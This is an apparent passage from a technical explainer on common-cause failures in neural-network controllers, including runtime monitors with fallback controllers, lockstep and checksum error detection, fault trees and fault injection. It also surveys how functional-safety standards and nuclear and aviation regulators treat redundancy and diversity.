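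The monitor must switch early enough. Suppose the car is y metres from the centre and drifts outwards at w metres per second. Up to T seconds can pass before the fallback's steering takes effect, and in that time the network may accelerate the car outwards at up to n m/s². The fallback then accelerates it back towards the centre at a m/s². The largest offset is

peak = y + wT + ½nT² + (w + nT)²/(2a)

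The first three terms give the offset when the fallback takes effect, and the last gives how much farther the car moves sideways before that motion stops. The monitor switches to the fallback when the sum of these terms, the peak offset, reaches 1.0 m.

The table is for a car travelling at 30 m/s on a straight road, with n = 1, a = 2 and T = 0.25 seconds. T is the sum of the 0.05 seconds between checks and the 0.2 seconds for the switch and the steering motor.

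| Heading away from the lane's direction | Outward drift | Latest offset for switching | Apparent limit if T is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 0 m/s | 0.95 m | 1.00 m |
| 1 degree | 0.52 m/s | 0.69 m | 0.93 m |
| 2 degrees | 1.05 m/s | 0.29 m | 0.73 m |

A monitor that always switched at 0.9 m would therefore be too late for a car heading one degree outwards. If T were 0.5 seconds, a car heading two degrees outwards could not recover even from the lane centre.

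The engineers also need a rule for returning control to the network. If the monitor switched back as soon as the predicted peak fell below 1.0 m, the two controllers might alternate rapidly. It could instead wait until the peak is below 0.3 m.

### The design on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two systems of this kind. In one, a neural network controls a motor that moves a horizontal arm to keep a freely swinging rod balanced upright at the arm's end. The monitor combines the angles and speeds into a single number, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback should be able to recover. It switches to the fallback when the number reaches 1 and returns control to the network when the number falls below 0.1.

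When the researchers pushed the pendulum, the network began to lose control, and the fallback brought the pendulum back into balance. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds. The network's commands took up to 3.98 milliseconds to arrive, just within the 4 milliseconds allowed, and the monitor would also have switched to the fallback if they had been late.

Between checks, one bad command could push the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the monitor reacts, so a guarantee requires predicting the state one step ahead. Nesti and colleagues omitted this prediction to save computation and because their estimate of the region was cautious. They sampled states on the region's boundary, varied their model's parameters by 5%, and found no state from which the fallback failed. These tests are good evidence that the margin is sufficient, but they do not prove it.

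The other system was a small rover that drove along a corridor. As the rover neared an obstacle, the safe controller limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1.0 m/s, and stopped it if it came too close. The rover stopped without a collision when the researchers drove it at a wall at about 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command followed within 100 milliseconds. They also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The safe controller limited the rover's speed near the walls, and the rover still completed the course.

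Stopping is easier for a rover than for a car. A car braking from 30 m/s at 5 m/s² takes six seconds and 90 m to stop, and the fallback still needs the lane's position to keep the car in its lane throughout.

### Monitors that share a sensor or training data

On the rover, the network, the monitor and the fallback all used distances from the same lidar. If the lidar overstated the distance to a wall, all three would be wrong together. Nesti and colleagues recognise this and recommend a separate check for sensor faults, but do not include one in their work. All three also ran on one chip under one hypervisor, a program that keeps operating systems apart, so a fault in the chip or the hypervisor could affect them all.

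A shared camera would undermine the lane-keeping car's switching rule in the same way. If a damaged mount makes the measured offset 0.3 m too small and the car is heading one degree outwards, the monitor switches to the fallback at a measured offset of 0.69 m, when the real offset is 0.99 m. The car then reaches a real offset of about 1.3 m, and the fallback steers it towards a point 0.3 m from the true centre.

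Some monitors check the network instead of the car. Cheng and colleagues describe one that records which neurons are active for each training image. In operation, it rejects the network's output if the activation pattern did not occur in training. This can detect unfamiliar scenes such as a first snowfall. But if the network learned to follow a guard rail instead of the lane line, a road with a misplaced guard rail may produce a familiar pattern, and the monitor would accept the wrong steering angle. It would also fail to detect a bias present throughout the training data, such as a driver's habit of keeping left.

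Another kind of monitor checks for changes in the network's recent outputs, for example by comparing the last 100 with the last 200. Collecting 100 images takes five seconds at 20 images a second, but a car heading one degree away from the lane's direction leaves its lane in less than two seconds.

Engineers should measure how often a monitor fails when it is needed. Suppose the network alone leaves the lane on one bend in 1,000, and the monitor failed to react correctly in one of 1,000 staged dangerous situations. Multiplying the two rates predicts one lane departure in a million bends. To check this, engineers could collect 200 drives in which the network fails and replay them with the monitor switched on. If the monitor reacts too late in ten of these drives, the estimated rate is 5% of one in 1,000, or one in 20,000 bends.

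### Identical cores and staggered execution

Two processor cores that run the same program can detect random hardware errors by comparing their outputs, but the comparison misses an error if both cores make the same one. *SafeLS* (Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) explains that a disturbance in the clock signal or the power supply may reach both cores. If the cores are in exactly the same electrical state at that moment, they may produce the same wrong result.

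Staggered lockstep prevents this by running one core slightly behind the other. In the SafeLS design, one core receives its inputs immediately and the other typically receives them two or three clock cycles later. The hardware delays the first core's outputs by the same number of cycles before comparing them with the second core's. A disturbance then hits the two cores at different points in the program, so their errors should differ. For example, one may be adding two numbers while the other is loading a value from memory.

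When the cores' outputs differ, the hardware cannot determine which core is right, so it raises an alarm. Repeating the calculation is often a sufficient response. Sarraseca and colleagues give the example of braking software that runs every 50 milliseconds and must reach a decision within 200 milliseconds, which leaves time to run it again.

Neural networks usually run on graphics processors or other fast chips, which may lack lockstep hardware. Sarraseca and colleagues cite work on diverse execution on graphics processors through software alone. In principle, a program can run each calculation twice and send the copies to different parts of the chip at different times, so that a disturbance affects them differently. In *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains*, Abella, Cazorla and colleagues (2023) propose using a small, separate processor, the "safety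 island", to organise such repeated runs on the fast chip. Their paper describes a concept and does not measure how many errors the repeated runs would catch.

Running a network twice to compare the results takes up to twice the computation. The comparison also requires repeatable arithmetic. If the chip adds numbers in a varying order, two correct runs may differ slightly and set off false alarms. Allowing a small difference avoids these alarms but lets small errors through.

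Neither method detects an error that is already in the program or its input. Both copies of a network will steer towards the same barrier if the network learned to do so in training, and both will receive the same corrupted image if the fault occurs before the hardware copies the image.

### Checksums in matrix operations

Checksums can detect many arithmetic errors without running the whole network twice. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying these two matrices gives the one on the right:

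[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6, and the rows of the second add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying these sums in pairs gives 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134, which must equal the sum of all the numbers in the result. If a hardware error turns the 22 into 26, the result adds up to 138 and the check fails.

For large matrices, the check takes far less arithmetic than the multiplication itself. Kosaian and Rashmi (2021), in *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs*, further reduce the time it adds. Some layers of a network spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, which leaves some of the chip's arithmetic units idle. Their program runs the checks on these units and uses the ordinary method in other layers. This cut the extra running time by a factor of 1.09 to 5.3, depending on the network, compared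 with using the ordinary method throughout.

The method covers a single wrong number in the output of a matrix multiplication. Two errors of +4 and −4 would cancel in the sum, although additional checksums with different weightings can detect them. Kosaian and Rashmi leave errors in memory to error-correcting codes and assume that other hardware protects the chip's control logic. Other steps, such as ReLU functions, need to run twice. Floating-point rounding can also make the two sums differ slightly, so the check must ignore very small errors.

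Because each channel checks its own arithmetic, a checksum can detect a disturbance that produces the same wrong number in channels A and B, which comparing the two would miss. But a checksum doesn't detect wrong weights, so the system can still steer the wrong way when the chip multiplies the matrices correctly.

### Tracing shared causes on paper

Engineers use dependent-failure analysis before building a system to look for causes that can affect several channels. One common tool is a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the accident, called the top event, and branches into the combinations of events that could produce it. For the lane-keeping car, the top event might be "neither channel steers correctly", which requires a failure in A's branch and another in B's. If "power supply fails" appears in both branches, that one event is enough to cause the top event.

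A common-cause event can account for most of the failure probability in a fault tree even if it is rare. If two channels each fail independently in one of every 10,000 hours, and their shared power supply fails in one of every million, the supply causes 99% of the joint failures.

Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment*, extend such analysis to software in nuclear power plants. They first draw the fault tree for the hardware, then add to it unsafe commands and incorrect information passed between components. This helps them find software that could disable several redundant units at once. They demonstrate the method on example systems with very limited design information and test data, so their results don't assess the risk at any real plant.

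They also warn that diversity makes a system more complex, can add errors and may not remove every systematic cause of failure. If the engineers give channel B its own camera, map and compiler, they must calibrate, update and test two of each, and a mistake in the comparison between A and B could disable both.

A fault tree contains only the causes that someone has thought of. Engineers can trace a power cable from one box to the next, but they can't tell from millions of weights that a type of road was missing from the training data. They therefore need to supplement the analysis of learned channels with tests.

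### Injecting one fault into every channel

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds. Injecting faults into one channel at a time can miss a common cause. If engineers shift the detected lane line by 0.3 m in channel A or B alone, the comparison between the channels raises an alarm. If they make the same shift in both, the channels still agree, so the car drives 0.3 m off-centre with no alarm.

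The engineers should therefore run each drive four times, once with no fault, once with the fault in A, once with it in B, and once with it in both. They should insert a camera fault before the image reaches either channel. If the monitor and fallback use that camera, they must receive the faulty image too. Nesti and colleagues doubled the speed commands in their test, but this fault was in the network alone, so the monitor and fallback still had correct distances. A stricter test would have made the lidar report every wall as half a metre farther away than it was.

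The engineers can vary the size of the fault to find out how much the system can withstand. A shift of 0.1 m may be harmless, while one of 0.6 m takes the car out of its lane on the next sharp bend. They can also vary the timing, for example by delaying the images to both channels by up to half a second.

Such tests estimate how likely the car is to fail when the fault occurs, but not how often the fault occurs. If the car stays in its lane in 300 independent runs with a shared fault, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of such cases. If the fault occurs once in 10,000 hours, it should then cause a lane departure less than once in a million hours. This estimate depends on the assumed frequency of the fault and on how closely the injected fault resembles the real one. For example, painting grey spots on an image may not reproduce the glare of a dirty lens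 in low sun.

The table compares the defences for seven causes. A "yes" assumes that the defence itself works as designed.

| Cause | Diverse networks with voting | Different sensors | Monitor and simple fallback | Lockstep or checksums | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the training data | Only if another dataset fills it | Only if the other channel's data fill it | Yes, if neither part learned from the same data | No | Conditions that no dataset covers and the fallback can't handle |
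| Dirty lens or damaged mount | No, if they share the camera | Yes | Only with a separate sensor | No | Faults in shared calibration |
| Heavy rain or snow | Partly | Partly | Only if the fallback's sensor still works | No | Weather that blinds every sensor |
| Brief disturbance in a chip's power | Yes, on separate chips with separate supplies | No | Yes, on a separate chip and supply | Yes, for most calculation errors | Complete loss of a shared supply |
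| Compiler or library fault | Only with different tools | No | Only with different tools | Checksums may detect some arithmetic errors | Faults in tools that all parts use |
| Wrong software update | Only if one channel doesn't receive it | No | Only if the fallback and monitor don't receive it | No | Updates that reach every part |
| Wrong requirement | No | No | No | No | Every part that follows the requirement |

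## What standards and regulators ask for

Engineers have to convince an assessor or a regulator that their defences against common-cause failures work. What they must show depends on the industry. ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory. Regulators issue binding rules, as well as guidance that describes acceptable ways to follow the rules.

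### Credit for a second channel

Under IEC 61508, adding a second channel can let developers claim a higher safety level. Assessors rate each element's systematic capability (SC) from 1 to 4, based on their confidence that it is protected well enough against systematic faults for the matching safety integrity level. According to Part 2 of the 2010 edition, as quoted by the safety consultancy Kenexis, two elements that each have capability N count together as SC N + 1 if they are sufficiently independent and the safety function fails only when both have a systematic fault.

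Developers must justify this independence with a common-cause failure analysis showing that interference between the elements, or between them and their environment, is unlikely enough for the required integrity level. Suggested ways to achieve independence include producing the same result by different methods, using different types of equipment, and avoiding shared power supplies and maintenance procedures. Developers can't repeat the step to reach SC N + 2.

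If channels A and B each had SC 2, they could together count as SC 3, provided they were independent. They would not meet that condition if they shared a camera.

Each step up the integrity scale lowers the acceptable failure probability by a factor of ten. When either channel can do the job alone, adding B achieves that reduction only if B fails at most one time in ten when A fails. In the earlier example of 10,000 bends, B failed on 40 of the 100 bends where A failed, so adding B cut the failure rate by a factor of only 2.5. Assessors do not calculate systematic capability this way, but it is a useful check on the claim.

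Kenexis disagrees with vendors who claim that diverse devices make systematic failures unlikely. It also points out that IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industries, defines systematic capability but never uses it in a requirement.

Each channel needs its own rating before this rule applies, and a learned channel is hard to rate because the techniques in Part 3 of the 2010 edition are meant for programs that people write. Part 3 mentions artificial intelligence only as a way to correct faults, and advises against that use at SIL 2 and above. An IEC committee has been working on a third edition.

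ISO and IEC addressed learned software in *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- In Class I, developers can apply existing functional-safety standards.
- In Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify other methods that provide the necessary properties.
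- In Class III, no known set of methods does so.

A small network that reads an offset and a heading might belong in Class II, because engineers can prove some of its properties. A network that steers from camera images is harder to place in that class. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, TS 22440, meant to add requirements, but it was still a draft in 2025.

Assessors' only guidance on repeatability is still the informative list of software properties in IEC 61508, which sets no limit on how much results may vary.

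### Road vehicles

The current edition of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, dates from 2018. It uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the most demanding. Developers can split a level D requirement between two elements that each meet level B, if they show that the elements are sufficiently independent. A dependent-failure analysis has to rule out both common-cause and cascading failures. According to a note in the standard, duplicating hardware or software is generally not enough to lower the level, because the copies share design faults.

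Analysts look for shared causes such as common inputs, which would include a camera that serves both A and B. They could also list common training data as a shared development fault, but the 2018 edition was not written with trained networks in mind.

ISO 26262 relies on configuration management for repeatable evidence. Developers must be able to identify each work product and reproduce it under controlled conditions. For a learned controller, these work products would reasonably include the training data, the seeds and the training program.

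ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when low sun hides the lane line from a working camera. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, to AI in cars. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. Developers who follow it build a safety argument from evidence about the data, the training and the tests. None of the three documents sets a numerical limit on how often two systems may fail together.

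### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) directly addresses the consistency of training. It introduces "learning assurance", a set of objectives for data, training and verification. The paper is non-binding guidance for early projects.

Under one objective, EASA asks applicants to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, meaning how the trained model changes when they replace some training examples, mislabel others or start from different random weights. EASA connects this analysis with the repeatability of the learning process. Under another objective, applicants check that a slight change in the trained model's input does not sharply change its output. They check this across all the system's operating conditions, and again after converting the model for the aircraft's computer.

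For the lane-keeping networks, a fixed seed would help engineers reproduce one training run but would not satisfy the first objective. They might instead train channel A with 20 seeds and compare the largest offsets on the same bends. If the largest offset was about 0.7 m for 19 networks and 1.1 m for the other, the training method would be unstable, even if each run was exactly reproducible. EASA doesn't prescribe a number of runs or an acceptable spread.

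Aviation guidelines also normally allow less rigorous development when parts are independent. ARP4754B, an industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, calls for level A, the strictest development level, for the most dangerous failures. If two independent parts must both fail to cause the accident, developers can instead develop both at level B, or one at A and the other at C. EASA's concept paper rules out such reductions for items within a machine-learning component until the industry has more experience, so an applicant could not use the independence of two such items to justify less rigorous development of either.

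EASA began turning its guidance into formal specifications with a proposal in November 2025, and took comments until February 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are jointly developing a process standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, which was still a draft in mid-2025. According to members of the working group, developers can choose between exact and approximate replication when they implement a trained model in the aircraft's software. Exact replication means the software must compute what the model's description specifies. For approximate replication, developers state a permitted difference and verify that the software stays within it. Both options apply to converting a finished network, and neither requires a second training run to produce the same network.

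### Binding rules for American reactors

Nuclear regulators have worried about common-cause failures since the 1960s. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a guide for staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), quotes several binding rules. General Design Criterion 22 requires designers to ensure that the effects of natural events, maintenance, testing and accidents on redundant channels do not disable the protection function, or to show that the design is acceptable on another defined basis. Designers must also use techniques such as functional diversity "to the extent practical". Criterion 26 is more specific and requires two independent systems with different design principles to control the nuclear reaction.

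For newer applications, the regulations also require compliance with the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, a standard for reactor safety systems. That edition has no clause on common-cause failure. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposes adopting the 2018 edition, which has one. Only the clause's first sentence would be binding. It requires the design and development of a safety system to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat its function. The NRC considers the rest guidance.

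The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the planned publication date for the final rule. The NRC proposed that the rule take effect 30 days after publication.

### The change in the NRC's policy

US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules do not specify how an applicant should address common-cause failures in digital systems. The Commission settled that in a 1993 policy that relied on diversity. NRC staff proposed expanding the policy on 10 August 2022, and the Commission approved the expansion with edits on 25 May 2023, according to the NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls (I&C)*. The new policy keeps the older path and adds a risk-based one, which allows an applicant to omit a diverse automatic backup, even for a system of high safety significance, if the risk assessment justifies it.

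The policy has four points:

1. Applicants assess the plant's defence in depth and diversity, in proportion to the risk. Defence in depth means successive layers of protection that must all fail before the public comes to harm.
2. They analyse each postulated common-cause failure with realistic assumptions, a risk-informed approach or both.
3. They show that the failure can be reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that it is not risk significant. If it is significant and their other measures are inadequate, they must provide a diverse means of protection.
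4. They provide displays and manual controls in the main control room that are unlikely to fail from the same cause, or propose another approach that is equally safe.

In the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, the staff had written that the assessment "may" demonstrate what the third point describes, and the Commission changed "may" to "must".

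The staff guide that puts the policy into practice is not binding, so applicants may depart from it, but they must identify the differences and explain how their alternative complies with the regulations.

### International positions and the 2024 paper on AI

Regulators from several countries have been developing a common position on common-cause failure through the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body. In *Nuclear Energy Agency's Consensus Position on the Common Cause Failure*, Garcia describes an evaluation framework based on this work, which was still in progress. Under the framework, diversity is the primary means of protecting a plant from systematic faults in digital systems where such protection is needed. The framework also accepts risk-informed analysis. It is not legally binding.

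It recommends that engineers review every change, at any stage of a system's life, for its effect on common-cause failure, and re-examine the earlier analyses if the change could have one. This recommendation would affect learned controllers in particular. Retraining A and B on the same new images would clearly call for such a review, because it could give both the same new weakness.

None of these documents was written for learned software. In 2024, the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, the first joint statement on the subject by nuclear regulators. It is explicitly neither a requirement nor guidance.

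The three regulators state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They also consider testing alone unable to give significant assurance that most AI systems are safe. They suggest that safety may have to come from the surrounding architecture, for example conventional components that limit the AI's outputs. In many applications, they would combine the AI with the simplest technology that can prevent its unknown failures from causing harm. They also warn that installing the same AI at several reactors could cause a common-cause failure across all of them.

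The regulators sort applications by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. The most demanding category contains systems whose failure could significantly affect safety and whose output people cannot check in time. A learned protection algorithm would belong in this category, and either it would have to work properly or more robust systems would have to mitigate its failures.

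Later work has been narrower. The NRC reports that it is building on the paper with French and German organisations, but their project deals with language processing for regulators, such as classifying event reports. An OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) project on AI that monitors plant data concluded that explaining an AI's output is not enough where safety is at stake, and that defence in depth remains fundamental. The agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* also recommends working groups on standards for verifying AI. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reported the project's findings in April.

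In 2024 the NRC also reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and judged the framework generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need clarification. A general requirement to address common-cause failures can apply to a neural network, but applicants still have no agreed way to meet it.

| Field | Status of the main documents | Repeatable evidence | Independence between channels |
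|---|---|---|---|
| General industry | IEC 61508, voluntary standard | A listed property without a threshold | Common-cause analysis before a pair earns a higher capability |
| Cars | ISO 26262, voluntary standard | Developers can reproduce each work product | Dependent-failure analysis before they split a requirement |
| Aircraft | EASA concept paper, guidance | Analysis of how far training results vary | No reduced rigour inside a machine-learning component |
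| US reactors | Design criteria, binding; NRC staff guide, not binding | Tests on a system that accurately represents the installed one | Diversity, or another measure that the applicant justifies |

### Two learned channels in a reactor

If A and B were retrained to watch a reactor's sensors and shut the reactor down in an emergency, NRC staff would normally treat the shutdown system as highly safety significant, so the applicant would need a detailed assessment. The staff guide offers several ways to address a possible common-cause failure.

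**Diversity within the system.** The applicant would have to show that each channel can perform the safety function alone and reliably in accident conditions. The channels could not depend on common components or be vulnerable to the same common-cause failures. They also could not share power supplies, memory, communication modules or engineering tools if one failure in any of these could defeat both channels. Periodic checks would have to confirm that each channel still works.

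Separate chips and cables would meet only part of this, because A and B could still share a training program, a labelling tool or a set of simulated accidents. The NRC has no accepted score for how much diversity is enough. It cites one method of measuring diversity, but says that nobody has benchmarked it and that applicants should not rely on it alone.

An applicant can use testing to rule out a common-cause failure only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every executable path through the logic and every transition between operating modes. A device with ten on/off inputs has a manageable 1,024 input combinations, but about 1.07 billion (1,024³) sequences of three combinations. Continuous sensor readings require far more tests, and camera images make complete coverage infeasible.

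The tested system must also accurately represent the installed one. An applicant who tested the networks on a laboratory GPU and installed them on another chip would have to show that the change of chip makes no relevant difference. The tests must compare all outputs with expected results set in advance, so the applicant would have to explain any variation between runs or justify a tolerance for it.

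**Other measures.** The applicant may propose a different technique, with a technical basis and conditions for its use. The NRC's example is a watchdog timer, which puts equipment into a safe state if the software stops responding. Such a timer would detect a network that freezes but not one that produces a wrong output on time.

The applicant can also accept that A and B may fail together and provide a diverse backup to limit the consequences. The backup can perform a different function and need not meet every requirement for safety equipment, provided it is reliable enough and unlikely to fail from the same cause. A person can be the backup if there is enough time to act. In the lane-keeping car, a driver would have about 1.9 seconds to correct a one-degree heading error, which is very little for someone who isn't already watching the road.

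The assessment must also cover unneeded actions, such as both channels shutting down a healthy reactor. NRC staff warn that a partial response can be worse than none. If one part of an emergency cooling system starts and the display wrongly shows success, operators may take longer to notice the problem than if nothing had started.

The diverse backup seems the most realistic of these routes for a learned controller, and it is close to the advice in the 2024 paper. The applicant would then have to prove much less about A and B but a great deal about the backup, including that it does not depend on the sensors A and B use.

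### Prescribed diversity or a judgement of risk

The main argument for requiring diversity is that nobody can calculate how likely a digital common-cause failure is. NRC staff write that traditional design analysis cannot predict it. With a fixed rule, the public is protected without that number, and applicants know in advance what to build. According to the American Nuclear Society, a review committee supported the 1993 policy and advised the NRC to keep treating common-cause software failures as credible.

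Such a rule can also make a system seem safer than it is. Different people at two universities wrote Knight and Leveson's programs, yet some of the programs failed on the same inputs. A second system also adds parts, interfaces and maintenance work, each of which can cause new failures.

Supporters of risk-informed judgement would rather spend that effort where it reduces risk most. They argue that hazard analysis has improved greatly since 1993 and that other safety-critical industries already rely on it. The NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls Research* says the agency's researchers are studying whether evidence from one hazard analysis method, systems-theoretic process analysis, could replace traditional diversity. This method looks for unsafe commands and interactions as well as broken parts. Power Magazine reported that in July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor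 licensing that would allow more risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive requirements.

The disagreement over learned channels is about whether anyone can measure how much their failures depend on each other. Suppose a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years, and channels A and B each fail on one demand in 1,000. If B fails in 1% of the cases where A fails, both fail together about once in a million years. If B fails in 40% of those cases, both fail together about once in 25,000 years. If the limit is once in 100,000 years, the design meets it only in the first case.

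To meet that limit, the applicant must show that B fails in at most 10% of the cases where A fails. For 95% confidence, B would have to succeed in 29 independent cases where A failed, since 0.9²⁹ is just below 0.05. Finding 29 failures of A takes about 29,000 demands. A simulator could supply these demands if its emergencies resembled real ones.

An applicant can avoid estimating this dependence by assuming that A and B always fail together, in this case about once in 10,000 years. If an independent conventional backup fails on one demand in ten, the reactor then fails to shut down about once in 100,000 years, which just meets the limit. The applicant therefore needs a diverse backup under the risk-informed approach too, and the design is much the same as under the prescriptive rule.

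The two approaches differ more for systems whose failure has less serious consequences. For example, a learned program might only adjust the ventilation in an office building at the plant, with no connection to more important systems. If the applicant shows that its failure can't impair a safety function or leave the plant in a state that operators cannot reasonably manage, NRC staff do not expect a detailed diversity assessment. A second, differently designed ventilation controller would cost money and barely improve nuclear safety.
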